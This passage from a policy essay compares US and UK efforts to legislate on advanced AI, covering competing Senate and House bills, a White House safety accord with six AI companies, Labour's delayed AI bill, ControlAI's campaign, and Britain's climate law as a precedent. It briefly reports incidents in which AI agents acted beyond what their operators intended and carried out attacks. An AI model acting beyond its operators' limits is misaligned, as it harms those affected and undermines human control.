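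Some of the senators who blocked preemption hinted at what they would accept. Blackburn said that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed federal ones on children's online safety and privacy. Cantwell said the vote would let senators work together on a national framework, and in 2026 she still opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Both seem to have objected to giving up state laws without getting federal protections in return. Paul objected to federal power itself, so a stronger federal law would hardly satisfy him. A bill that traded preemption for strict national rules could win back some of the 99, but it would lose others.

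Supporters of the ban kept trying to pass it. By November 2025, opponents expected them to try to add it to the annual defense bill, and the letter published by Rep. Matsui's office opposed both the ban and related proposals. The White House (2026) then proposed a *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which Congress had not enacted by July 2026.

### Alarm and five bills

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned, and several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten humanity's existence. Solender reported that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who co-sponsors his bill, had written to congressional leaders that attacks by groups of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that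 a bipartisan Senate safety bill might appear as early as the following week.

Members already had several bills to choose from. Most of the duties in the table come from Roll Call, the Hawley-Blumenthal fine comes from the bill's text, and the information on the Sanders-Casar bill comes from a November 2026 article in Reason.

| Bill and sponsors | Main duties | Enforcement and penalties | State laws |
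|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act: Reps. Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | Large developers publish safety frameworks, including whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk | Commerce Department responsible for AI safety | Overrides state laws on AI development for three years |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act: Sens. Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | Developers of advanced systems take part in an Energy Department testing program | No release without taking part, and fines of at least $1 million a day | No override reported |
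| AI Kill Switch Act: Reps. Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | Developers keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models | Homeland Security may order a shutdown | No override reported |
| Thune-Klobuchar bill: Sens. Thune (R) and Amy Klobuchar (D) | Text unreleased in mid-September | Text unreleased | Text unreleased |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: Sen. Bernie Sanders (I) and Rep. Greg Casar (D) | Bans superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pauses advanced development | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | No override reported |

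The sponsors disagree about which part of the government should be in charge. Three bills each name a different department, and Sanders and Casar would create a fourth. Trahan said her bill would put safety work in Commerce, where the public could see it, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". That sounds like a criticism of Homeland Security, and perhaps of the Energy Department, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

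The bills also fall at different points between no new rules and a pause. Obernolte and Trahan's would make companies publish plans, Hawley and Blumenthal's would require testing of the companies' systems, and Sanders and Casar's would stop development. A member who says that AI could end humanity might support any of the five bills, or oppose them all if she thinks the first too weak, the last too drastic and the rest badly designed.

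The preemption clause in the Obernolte-Trahan bill made it unpopular with some safety advocates and some Democrats. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, still cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing about AI. This let him take credit for the effort without defending the clause, which divided his members.

OpenAI was the company most supportive of the bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Gold and Wu. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself. Cantwell and Cruz had both voted to protect state laws in 2025, but she was not part of the negotiations he had now joined.

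Republican leaders did little to force a decision. Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. Thune called the bill with Klobuchar the "right approach" but wondered whether it would gain support. His deputy, John Barrasso, did not think any solution was close to a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its weekly policy lunch. The House was about to leave for a six-week recess.

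The worried members might have agreed under different conditions. In September they had only a few weeks, and leaders who opposed new rules controlled the calendar. Solender notes that Congress tends to legislate across party lines after a crisis. After the pandemic and the January 6 attack, it passed $1.2 trillion in infrastructure spending, a semiconductor bill and a gun safety law. The incidents involving AI agents had caused alarm, but most voters had not felt their effects directly, as they had with the pandemic.

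### From "hoax" to accord

On September 14, President Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX", and compared it to his impeachments. He said the same day that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also said the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Tillis disputed the word "hoax", though he too wanted regulation to start with the industry.

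Fifteen days later, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. He had just ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of checks.

1. Companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and try to make sure that models do not hack into other systems.
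2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

The four layers are fairly specific about who checks whom but much less specific about what counts as safe enough. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards themselves. The accord creates no legal duty, so it is not a binding safety measure, although Trump called it "morally binding".

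The accord says that turning its measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense, though the companies commit to them anyway. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wanted stronger rules, called the accord "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership. Sacks's remark suggested that the work was done. Amodei could cite the possibility of later laws, and Sacks the commitments already made. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes Trump calling the agreement "almost like a constitution". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

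Trump's own position on binding rules became vaguer. His posts in mid-September had ruled out almost every new law, but the accord made at least one possible again, a law based on the four layers. He also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he named no potential members.

The accord let Trump respond to public concern about AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from September 17 to 20, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good. He also kept the support of an industry whose leaders were paying for his side's campaigns. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump.

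Voters do not seem to have found the answer very convincing. A Reuters poll published in October found that most thought the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). The Republican losses in November had many other causes, so they do not show whether the accord helped.

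The accord gained deadlines in December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Public deadlines give the companies slightly more reason to keep their promises, because missing one will make them easier to criticize, but the only penalty is still embarrassment.

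### Counting to sixty

Even if all 42 incoming senators who have voiced concern backed the same bill, it would be 18 votes short of the 60 needed to end debate on most Senate bills. Another 18 senators could support it for other reasons, as the 99 senators who voted together in 2025 did. They might care about children, China or the cost of a cyberattack on a hospital.

Adding detail to a bill makes it harder to pass. Suppose that each contested clause turns away a tenth of the senators who would otherwise support the bill, and that senators judge each clause independently. With three such clauses, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, of the original supporters remain.

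| Contested clauses | Supporters left, starting from the 42 | Supporters needed at the start to finish with 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 60 |
| 1 | 38 | 67 |
| 2 | 34 | 75 |
| 3 | 31 | 83 |
| 4 | 28 | 92 |
| 5 | 25 | More than 100 |

A serious safety bill has to specify which models it covers, who tests them, what happens if a model fails, how large the fines are and whether states may set stricter rules. All five clauses could easily be contested. On these assumptions, the bill could not pass even if all 100 senators supported the general idea at the start.

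The assumptions are too pessimistic in one respect, because opposition to the clauses overlaps. A senator who dislikes government testing probably dislikes large fines as well. If the same tenth of initial supporters objected to all five clauses, 67 would be enough.

A preemption clause can also gain votes. A testing bill with the support of all 54 Democrats and three Republicans would be three votes short of the 60 it needs to proceed. If adding preemption attracted eight Republicans and lost four Democrats, the bill would have 61 votes. If it lost ten Democrats instead, the bill would have only 55. Obernolte and Trahan chose a limited version that overrides only laws related to AI development, for three years. That makes sense if they wanted to lose few Democrats. Nobody has published a count of how many votes the clause gains or loses in the Senate.

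Trump's opposition makes it even harder to enact a bill. To override a veto, Congress needs two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. With 54 senators and the 259 House seats they had secured by November 6, Democrats would need 13 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. They would need only six Republican senators to end debate. Sponsors therefore have good reason to seek a bill that Trump would sign, even if they have to weaken it.

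Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could try to insert AI rules into routine bills that must pass every year. A Republican who disliked the AI section would then have to vote against a whole bill, such as the defense budget, to stop it. Supporters of the ban on state AI laws tried the same approach in 2025. Their experience suggests that it fails if the section is unpopular enough for four or five members to hold up the rest of the bill.

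### What vague concern hides and what it leaves open

Critics of vagueness usually complain that it hides disagreement until the vote. Members who say that AI needs guardrails all appear to agree. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who wants to chair the House Science Committee, said that her party would develop "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation". Few Democrats will object to that. Objections begin with specific clauses, such as preemption, and by then sponsors may have spent months on a bill that never had the support it seemed to have.

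Advocates can also misjudge how much work remains. If they count 42 worried senators as 42 votes, they may refuse a compromise they need. The public can make the same mistake and reward members who voice concern but take no political risk.

Vagueness leaves members free to support a bill later. A senator who has only voiced concern can back any of the five bills without contradicting herself. If she had promised never to override a state law, it would be harder for her to accept preemption in exchange for strict testing. In Schneider and Thomson's experiment, voters punished a politician more for breaking a clear promise than for casting the same vote after a vague one. Cantwell's condition that a federal standard must not be too weak leaves her room to bargain. In November 2025, opponents of the ban on state AI laws wrote to party leaders objecting to a "sweeping moratorium". A signer could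 later accept a three-year override limited to AI development and say, with some justification, that it was not sweeping.

A senator's vagueness about AI risk helps a coalition if she is undecided or has decided to bargain, but does harm if she has privately decided to vote no. Cosponsorship of a specific bill helps to tell these cases apart. If the senators who voice concern are waiting for a bill to support, the short list of cosponsors on Hawley and Blumenthal's bill should grow quickly in 2027, when a friendlier leadership controls the floor. If the list hardly grows and no rival bill attracts them either, their concern was probably hiding disagreement.

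### Leaving the details to agencies

Members who cannot settle a dispute can also pass a law that leaves it unresolved. Sunstein describes this as a second kind of incomplete agreement, in which people accept a general standard but disagree about what it requires. He argues that Congress could create many large regulatory agencies only in this way. Legislators who would never have agreed on a limit for each pollutant could agree that limits should be "reasonable" and leave the numbers to officials.

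Congress could similarly require AI developers to pass "adequate" tests before releasing a model, and let an agency decide which models need testing and what counts as a pass. In the table of contested clauses, moving two of the five disputes to an agency would reduce the number of initial supporters needed from more than 100 to 83. There is also a practical reason to delegate, since a threshold that Congress wrote in 2027 might be useless by 2028.

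In *Delegating Powers* (1999), the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran explain when Congress leaves the details of a law to an agency. Legislators weigh the time and expertise needed to write the details themselves, and the chance that committees will distort the result, against the risk that an agency will choose a policy they dislike. Epstein and O'Halloran examined major laws passed after the Second World War and found that Congress gave the executive less discretion when the other party held the presidency.

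A vague AI law would be hard to pass in 2027 because it needs votes from both Democrats and cautious Republicans. The subject is technical, which favors leaving the details to agencies, and doing so would win over cautious Republicans. But it would make Democrats nervous, because the agencies will answer to a president who thinks companies should police themselves. A Democrat who votes for "adequate" tests will expect Trump's officials to decide what is adequate. She may prefer to write strict numbers into the law, which would lose Republican votes.

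Several Democratic proposals seem intended to avoid this. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, wants an independent agency, though Trump has fired members of such agencies. Trahan's planned bill would have independent experts evaluate models against safety standards. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, has proposed a joint committee of both chambers modeled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The atomic energy committee let Congress give a new commission broad powers and closely monitor how it used them.

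Congress can also write a default that takes effect if an agency does nothing. In 1984 it told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste by fixed dates, and barred waste without a standard from landfills after those dates. Companies then had a reason to want the rules on time. An AI law could bar developers from releasing models above a certain size if the agency has not issued testing rules within a year. The default would be contested, and would probably be the hardest clause in the bill to agree on.

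Vague wording in statutes became riskier in 2024, when the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide what the words mean, unless Congress has plainly given the agency that choice. If members want officials to define "adequate", they should say so in the statute. A phrase left vague just to get a bill through, like the "undue or disproportionate burden" in the Cruz-Blackburn deal, would most likely end up in court.

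### Where matters stood in December 2026

Democrats will control both chambers from January, and aides and members described their plans to Reuters after the election. Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate, named protecting consumers from data centers' energy costs as one of his priorities. Trahan will pursue two bills that bear on advanced AI, one on independent testing and one on companies' liability when their systems cause harm. Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath. According to Reason's November article, he has also named a ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress. That ban is narrower than the superintelligence ban and should lose fewer votes, though it would still be one of the stricter proposals.

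Committee control lets Democrats call witnesses, demand documents and have a bill ready in case an accident changes opinion, all without 60 votes or a president's signature. In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked five companies to describe their security practices and report cases in which AI tools acted in ways their designers did not intend. The answers could provide the evidence that a more cautious member says she is waiting for.

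Some members are trying to build agreement before settling on a bill. Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, are starting a House caucus on AI safety. Whitesides rejects what he calls a "false choice" between doing nothing and banning AI. His position rules out both extremes but leaves open voluntary promises, compulsory reports, testing and licensing, which makes it a sensible way to recruit members. The caucus will eventually have to choose among those four, and Moran's kill-switch bill is the only one of the year's bills that comes from a founder.

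Opinions differ on whether Congress will pass an AI bill. Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules, and Reuters judged that any bill would face steep odds while he is president. Mills thought the probability of legislation "much higher than people anticipate", because a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, doubts that Congress will act against companies that help fund its members' campaigns. Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) sums up the incoming majority's argument as a demand for action on fast-growing AI. That argument is still level 2.

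The accord may be the easiest text for Congress to build on. Trump and six companies have signed it, and Tillis suggested in September that Congress could put some of the industry's own rules into law. A bill that made the four layers compulsory and fined companies for ignoring them would be a binding safety measure, similar in design to New York's rewritten RAISE Act. It would also force people to say whether they had meant the accord as "a start" or as a finished job. The minimum standards for internal controls are due four weeks after the new Congress meets, and members will then have wording to adopt, tighten or reject.

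## The British Labour Party's promise of binding AI rules

Unlike the American politicians who voiced concern about AI and then had to look for votes, the British Labour Party had a majority large enough to pass almost any bill its ministers agreed on. It won that majority in the general election of July 2024 after promising binding AI rules, but by December 2026 it had still not introduced the AI bill.

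### What Labour promised

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", a line Computer Weekly reprinted. Binding rules exclude two of the six options in the opening example, no new rules and voluntary promises. The rules would also cover only a few developers, so they would not apply to a hospital buying scheduling software. Labour did not say what duties the developers would have, who would enforce them or when the law would come. Compulsory reports, testing, licensing and a pause were all still possible. The promise belongs at the upper end of level 2 on the commitment scale, since the party said it would act by law but did not choose an instrument.

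Labour had been more specific earlier. Peter Kyle, its spokesman on science and technology in opposition, had listed duties to report plans for training models beyond certain capabilities, to test those models under independent oversight and to keep information secure. In February 2024 he said that a Labour government would make companies share testing information under a statutory code, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, a comparison of the parties by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contrasts Labour's plan to make developers release safety data with the simpler line in the manifesto. Kyle's proposals were at level 3, so the party became vaguer as the election approached. This may be only because manifestos are brief. But Labour was also far ahead in the polls, and Kartik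 and colleagues expect a front-runner to offer fewer details.

The wording softened again thirteen days after the election, when the king read out the new government's plans for legislation. *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. It used firmer wording elsewhere, saying in the sentence before that the government "will legislate" on workers' rights, and that it "will introduce" a bill on devolution. Ministers evidently chose not to make an equally firm commitment on AI. UKTN (2024), a technology news site, noted that the line was not an explicit commitment to a bill. Osborne Clarke found only two mentions of AI in the accompanying notes and guessed that the text needed more work or that ministers disagreed about the harder questions.

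### Delay without a reversal

Labour's promise was easier to put off because it set no date and named no duties. The AI bill had no deadline to miss, and the next general election is not due until August 2029. Because the promise named no duties, the government could also offer other measures in place of the bill. When peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, a minister pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill" and to the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first aims to make regulation support economic growth, and the second relies on companies for early access to their models. Neither puts a duty on the handful of companies that the manifesto promised to regulate.

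Parliamentarians who wanted a law didn't agree on one either, which let ministers turn down each proposal on its own terms.

- Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, wanted rules across all sectors. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists a first reading of his bill in March 2025, which is a formality, and no later stage.
- The Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a new oversight body and rules for the entire AI supply chain, Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reported.
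- Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, wanted to ban superintelligent AI, and introduced a bill to do so on September 8, 2026.

The government would not back Sobel's bill but said it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). A month later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address, questions the manifesto had left open two years before. Ministers were also due to reply to the human rights committee by November 14 but had not done so by December 1, when campaigners complained in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

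Meanwhile the warnings grew stronger. In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament about incidents, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, in which AI agents had acted beyond what their operators intended. He wrote in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) that the ability to control these systems "must advance with them". By early December Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, was warning that AI could develop faster than humans can control it, according to PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026).

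On December 6, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law to slow or regulate the most advanced AI. He told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, according to Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. This was a level 3 position, because he named an instrument and opposed it. Kyle had also taken a level 3 position, but in favor of independent testing.

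Even this was not an admitted reversal. Reynolds argued that no single country could pass such a law, without saying that Labour had changed its goal. In effect, he turned an unconditional manifesto promise into a "yes, if" promise two and a half years after the election, by adding the condition that other countries must act too.

### Whether voters minded

Voters have not had a general election at which to punish Labour for the delay, and AI probably won the party few votes in 2024. Verdict noted that technology was not one of the five missions Labour campaigned on that year. Pollsters do not seem to have measured how much AI mattered to voters in that election. Polls such as Lundgren and Tallberg's find wide support for putting safety first, but they don't measure how much weight voters give the issue. Even in the United States in 2026, AI ranked low among voters' priorities.

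MPs have heard little from their constituents about the subject. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, has about 50,000 British subscribers, who have sent a little over 10,000 emails. If all of those emails had gone to MPs, each MP would have received about 15. By contrast, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs in the campaign that led to Britain's climate law.

The delay also gave voters nothing definite to react to. In Schneider and Thomson's experiment on broken promises, respondents learned how the politician had voted. MPs have had no Labour AI bill to vote on, so a voter who wanted one would have to notice its absence. An accident could make people notice, and Labour's opponents could then quote the manifesto, which is clear enough on the main point to embarrass the party.

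### ControlAI's statement

Since December 2024, ControlAI has asked lawmakers in Westminster, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to sign a short statement calling on the government to keep its manifesto promise. The *Campaign Statement* notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Signers agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and that Britain can have AI's benefits while reducing its risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation" of the most powerful systems.

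Signing is level 2, the same as the manifesto. The text excludes voluntary promises but, like Labour's, includes no duty, regulator or date, and it does not commit the signer to vote a particular way. Because it defines no policy, it is more a reminder of someone else's promise than a pledge. The opening sentence only reports what experts have said, so a cautious member can sign without personally predicting extinction.

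*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, rates the campaign's request as a "high" commitment. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, and they disclose the conflict of interest. They report that 125 lawmakers had signed by May 5, 2026. Of these, 93 were in Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, which means about 7 percent of MPs had signed. ControlAI's web page *Superintelligent AI* still gave the total as "over 125" in August, so growth seems to have slowed. Among politicians who had a meeting and were not already supporters, about half signed. That rate is impressive for three staff members, though people who accept a meeting are probably more open to persuasion than those who refuse.

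The signatures led to debates and to legislative texts, but not to a law.

| Step | Who took it | Commitment level | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign statement, from December 2024 | 93 MPs and peers, 32 members of devolved legislatures | 2 | Two debates in the Lords in January 2026 |
| Shutdown amendment, March 2026 | 11 MPs as co-sponsors | 4 | In July, Sobel urged the Lords to take it up |
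| Letter backing Sobel's bill, September 2026 | More than 70 MPs and peers | 4 | The government refused its support |

The peers who opened the debates had ties to the campaign. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened the first, and Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, opened the second. Both had signed the statement and thanked ControlAI for its help, as the transcripts on Parallel Parliament (2026) and Parallel Parliament show. Debates of this kind end without a vote, so no peer had to go beyond level 2.

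Sobel drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency, much as the AI Kill Switch Act would in the United States. Attaching it to the government's cybersecurity bill was sensible because ministers control most debating time in the Commons and their own bills are sure to get some. Sobel's separate bill, which would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems in Britain, had no such advantage. Bills from individual members very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains.

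More than 70 lawmakers, including 15 former ministers, nevertheless asked Burnham to support it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Several, such as the Labour MP John McDonnell and the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith, had also signed the statement. British signers therefore seem much more willing than worried US senators to back a specific text. But signing a letter in favor of a bill that the government has already rejected carries little political risk for a backbencher, and it doesn't show how the same people would vote if their party leaders told them to oppose the bill.

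ControlAI's larger difficulty is that ministers, not the people who sign, decide what the government introduces, and ministers cannot publicly support a policy that the cabinet rejects. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 documented meetings on AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The assessors who counted these meetings warn that they are not evidence of undue influence, since ministers are supposed to meet companies. They also note that ControlAI concentrated on Parliament anyway. Still, if lobbyists help settle the details after an election, as Aragonès and Neeman expect, the companies had far more opportunity to make their case.

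### Could one country pass such a law?

Reynolds's main reason was access to AI models. He told the BBC that if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models", it would have rules and nobody to regulate. Constantin reported that officials also fear creating a regulator could end the AI Security Institute's early access to American systems. The institute recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. Without early access, the government would learn of such abilities later, perhaps at the same time as criminals.

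His other reason was that the race is mostly between the United States and China. He said it is "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear, according to Corbett's (2026) Press Association report, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*.

Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Who is right about access depends on whether a company would lose more by leaving the British market than by obeying the law. New York passed its RAISE Act without waiting for other governments, so a single jurisdiction can clearly impose reporting duties. Reynolds has a better case against strict testing, because even New York dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models, and an American company could more easily withhold a model from Britain than from New York.

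The point about other countries is strongest against Sobel's ban, since a company barred from building a system in London could build it in California. His supporters accept this, and they asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement, with the domestic ban as a first step. The point is weaker against the manifesto, because Labour promised to regulate a few companies, not to stop development abroad. Rules on what those companies sell or test in Britain could be useful even if the models are built elsewhere.

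A modest bill would show how much of the government's objection is about losing access to advanced models. Six companies have already agreed to internal safety teams and outside auditors under the White House accord. Britain could make both a legal condition of selling advanced models there. A company might still object to the precedent or the fines, but if it left, it would have to explain why it was leaving over duties it had already accepted in public.

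## Climate law in Britain, the United States and Australia

By May 2026, about 7 percent of British MPs had signed ControlAI's call for binding AI rules. Twenty years earlier, 64 percent of MPs signed a motion calling for a binding climate law, and Parliament passed one about two years later. Leading politicians in the United States and Australia also agreed in the late 2000s that government should act on climate change. But the US Senate never voted on its main climate bill, and Australia abolished its price on carbon emissions in 2014, two years after introducing it.

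### Britain: a draft bill before the parties competed

Before 2006 the main British parties played safe on the environment and did little, which Carter and Jacobs call a "passive consensus" in *Explaining Radical Policy Change*. Climate policies tend to raise some people's bills, and in 2000 hauliers and farmers angry about fuel prices had nearly brought the country to a standstill. Labour had promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20 percent below their 1990 level by 2010, but by 2006 ministers had admitted that they would miss the target.

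In late 2004, two campaigners at the environmental group Friends of the Earth thought of a different kind of target during a conversation, according to Carter and Childs in *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*. One of them, Bryony Worthington, disliked targets set for a single future year. Suppose a country that emits 100 units a year promises to cut that to 80 by the tenth year. If its emissions fall by 2 units every year, it emits 890 units over the decade. If they stay at 100 for nine years and drop to 80 in the tenth, it still meets the target but emits 980.

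The group's two-page draft bill would have required the government to cut emissions by 3 percent every year and report annually to Parliament, and would have docked ministers' pay for repeated failure. The campaigners deliberately left out how to make the cuts, to avoid a row that would distract from the bill, and did not even reject nuclear power. MPs who backed the bill therefore accepted the 3 percent target and a legal duty to meet it, but could still disagree about power stations, airports and taxes.

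Three MPs from different parties introduced the draft in April 2005, and the group then asked every MP to sign a motion calling for such a law. These motions have no legal effect, but they show party leaders how many MPs support a proposal. Local groups collected postcards from voters, and about 200 seemed to be enough to persuade an MP to sign. ControlAI's email campaign has produced far fewer messages per MP.

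Labour ministers at first resisted a climate bill. On September 1, 2006, David Cameron, who had become Conservative leader in December 2005 and wanted to rid his party of its "nasty" image, shared a platform with the director of Friends of the Earth and called for one. The Liberal Democrats declared their support the same day. David Miliband, the environment secretary, said privately, "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea." He announced a bill within six weeks.

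Carter and Jacobs call what followed a "competitive consensus", in which each party tried to look greener than its rivals. Before Cameron supported binding targets, a minister who proposed them had to persuade colleagues who feared that the Conservatives would attack them. His support largely removed that risk, but Labour now risked looking less green than the Conservatives. Cameron had become the clearer rival by backing a proposal that campaigners had already written. Downs had thought that neither party would face such a rival.

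Competition also made the bill stricter. Cameron published a model bill that added an independent committee to advise on targets, and the final act included one. Ministers had planned a 60 percent cut in emissions by 2050, but in October 2008 they accepted 80 percent and agreed to count aviation and shipping. They chose five-year budgets and rejected annual targets, which Miliband had called "silly" because one cold winter could push a government over its limit. On October 28, 2008, MPs voted for the Climate Change Act by 463 to 3.

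The 412 MPs who eventually signed the motion reached level 3 on the commitment scale by naming the instrument. Cameron reached level 4 with his model bill, and 463 MPs reached level 5 two years later. Few of them can have done it for votes, since only 5 to 10 percent of people named the environment as one of the major issues facing Britain between mid-2007 and mid-2010. Carter and Jacobs conclude that the parties competed because campaigners pressed them and because leaders wanted a certain image. Advisers told them that agreement between parties doesn't make green policies more popular but reduces the risk of punishment in the media and Parliament.

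Both accounts come partly from participants, since Jacobs advised Gordon Brown on climate policy during these years and Childs worked on the campaign. Still, everyone Carter and Jacobs interviewed thought Cameron's role was critical, including people from the Labour government, who had reason to claim more of the credit. Some Labour ministers also wanted the pressure. In December 2005 Brown, then chancellor, invited environmental groups to Downing Street and encouraged them to mobilize the public to make it easier for the government to act. Campaigners for an AI law have no equivalent ally at the top of the current government, as far as outsiders can tell.

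The act put its duty on the government, so it cost voters nothing at first. The costs came from later decisions. In 2009, while the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats opposed a new coal power station at Kingsnorth, the government banned new coal plants that lacked equipment to capture some of their carbon. It planned to pay for trial projects with a levy that would add 2 percent to household energy bills by 2020.

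The parties' agreement weakened in 2012 and 2013, when more Conservative MPs and right-wing newspapers attacked climate policy, and Cameron's government refused to set a new target for cleaner electricity. Parties can more easily promise more than the government when they are in opposition. But the act survived, and in a later briefing Friends of the Earth asked MPs to approve the seventh five-year budget before June 2026.

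### The United States: a goal becomes a bill for $3,100

American supporters of a climate law also thought the two main parties agreed. In 2008 both presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, backed versions of cap-and-trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits to emit. McCain had sponsored two such bills in the Senate, which won 43 votes in 2003 and 38 in 2005.

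In *Naming the Problem* (2013), a report on why the effort failed, the political scientist Theda Skocpol argues that this agreement had mostly disappeared before Obama took office. She cites the scores that the League of Conservation Voters gives members of Congress for their environmental votes. The gap between the parties' average scores grew from 29 points in 1990 to 73.5 in 2010. From 2007 McCain's score was lower than those of his party's congressional leaders, and he chose Sarah Palin, who doubted climate science, as his running mate, though someone who listened only to his speeches could have missed the change.

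In June 2009 the US House passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212. Senators spent the next year negotiating compromises, each of which failed. In July 2010 Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, gave up because no version was close to the 60 votes it needed. No senator had to reach level 5 in either direction.

Supporters of the cap-and-trade bill had divided the work in a way that helped their opponents. The U.S. Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of companies and environmental groups, negotiated the details in private, while separate campaigns paid for advertisements with messages such as "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security". The ads didn't explain what the bill would do for a particular family, partly because most of its terms were deals among industries, unions and advocates. In May 2009, only 24 percent of respondents to a Rasmussen poll said they understood what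 cap-and-trade meant.

Opponents filled the gap by renaming the policy "cap and tax" and claiming that it would cost each family up to $3,100 more a year for gas and electricity. The president of the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity told PBS about sending up a hot-air balloon with a banner that linked cap-and-trade to higher taxes, lost jobs and less freedom. People can compare $3,100 with their household budget more easily than they can picture a limit on national emissions.

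Supporters could dispute the number, but a smaller one would also have caused trouble. In *Learning from the cap and trade debate*, a reply to her critics, Skocpol describes a supporter of higher carbon prices who thought an extra $25 a month for electricity was not much. Skocpol thought it was far too much for most families. She proposed returning 75 to 80 percent of the revenue in yearly checks to every citizen, so that people would see the benefit as clearly as the cost.

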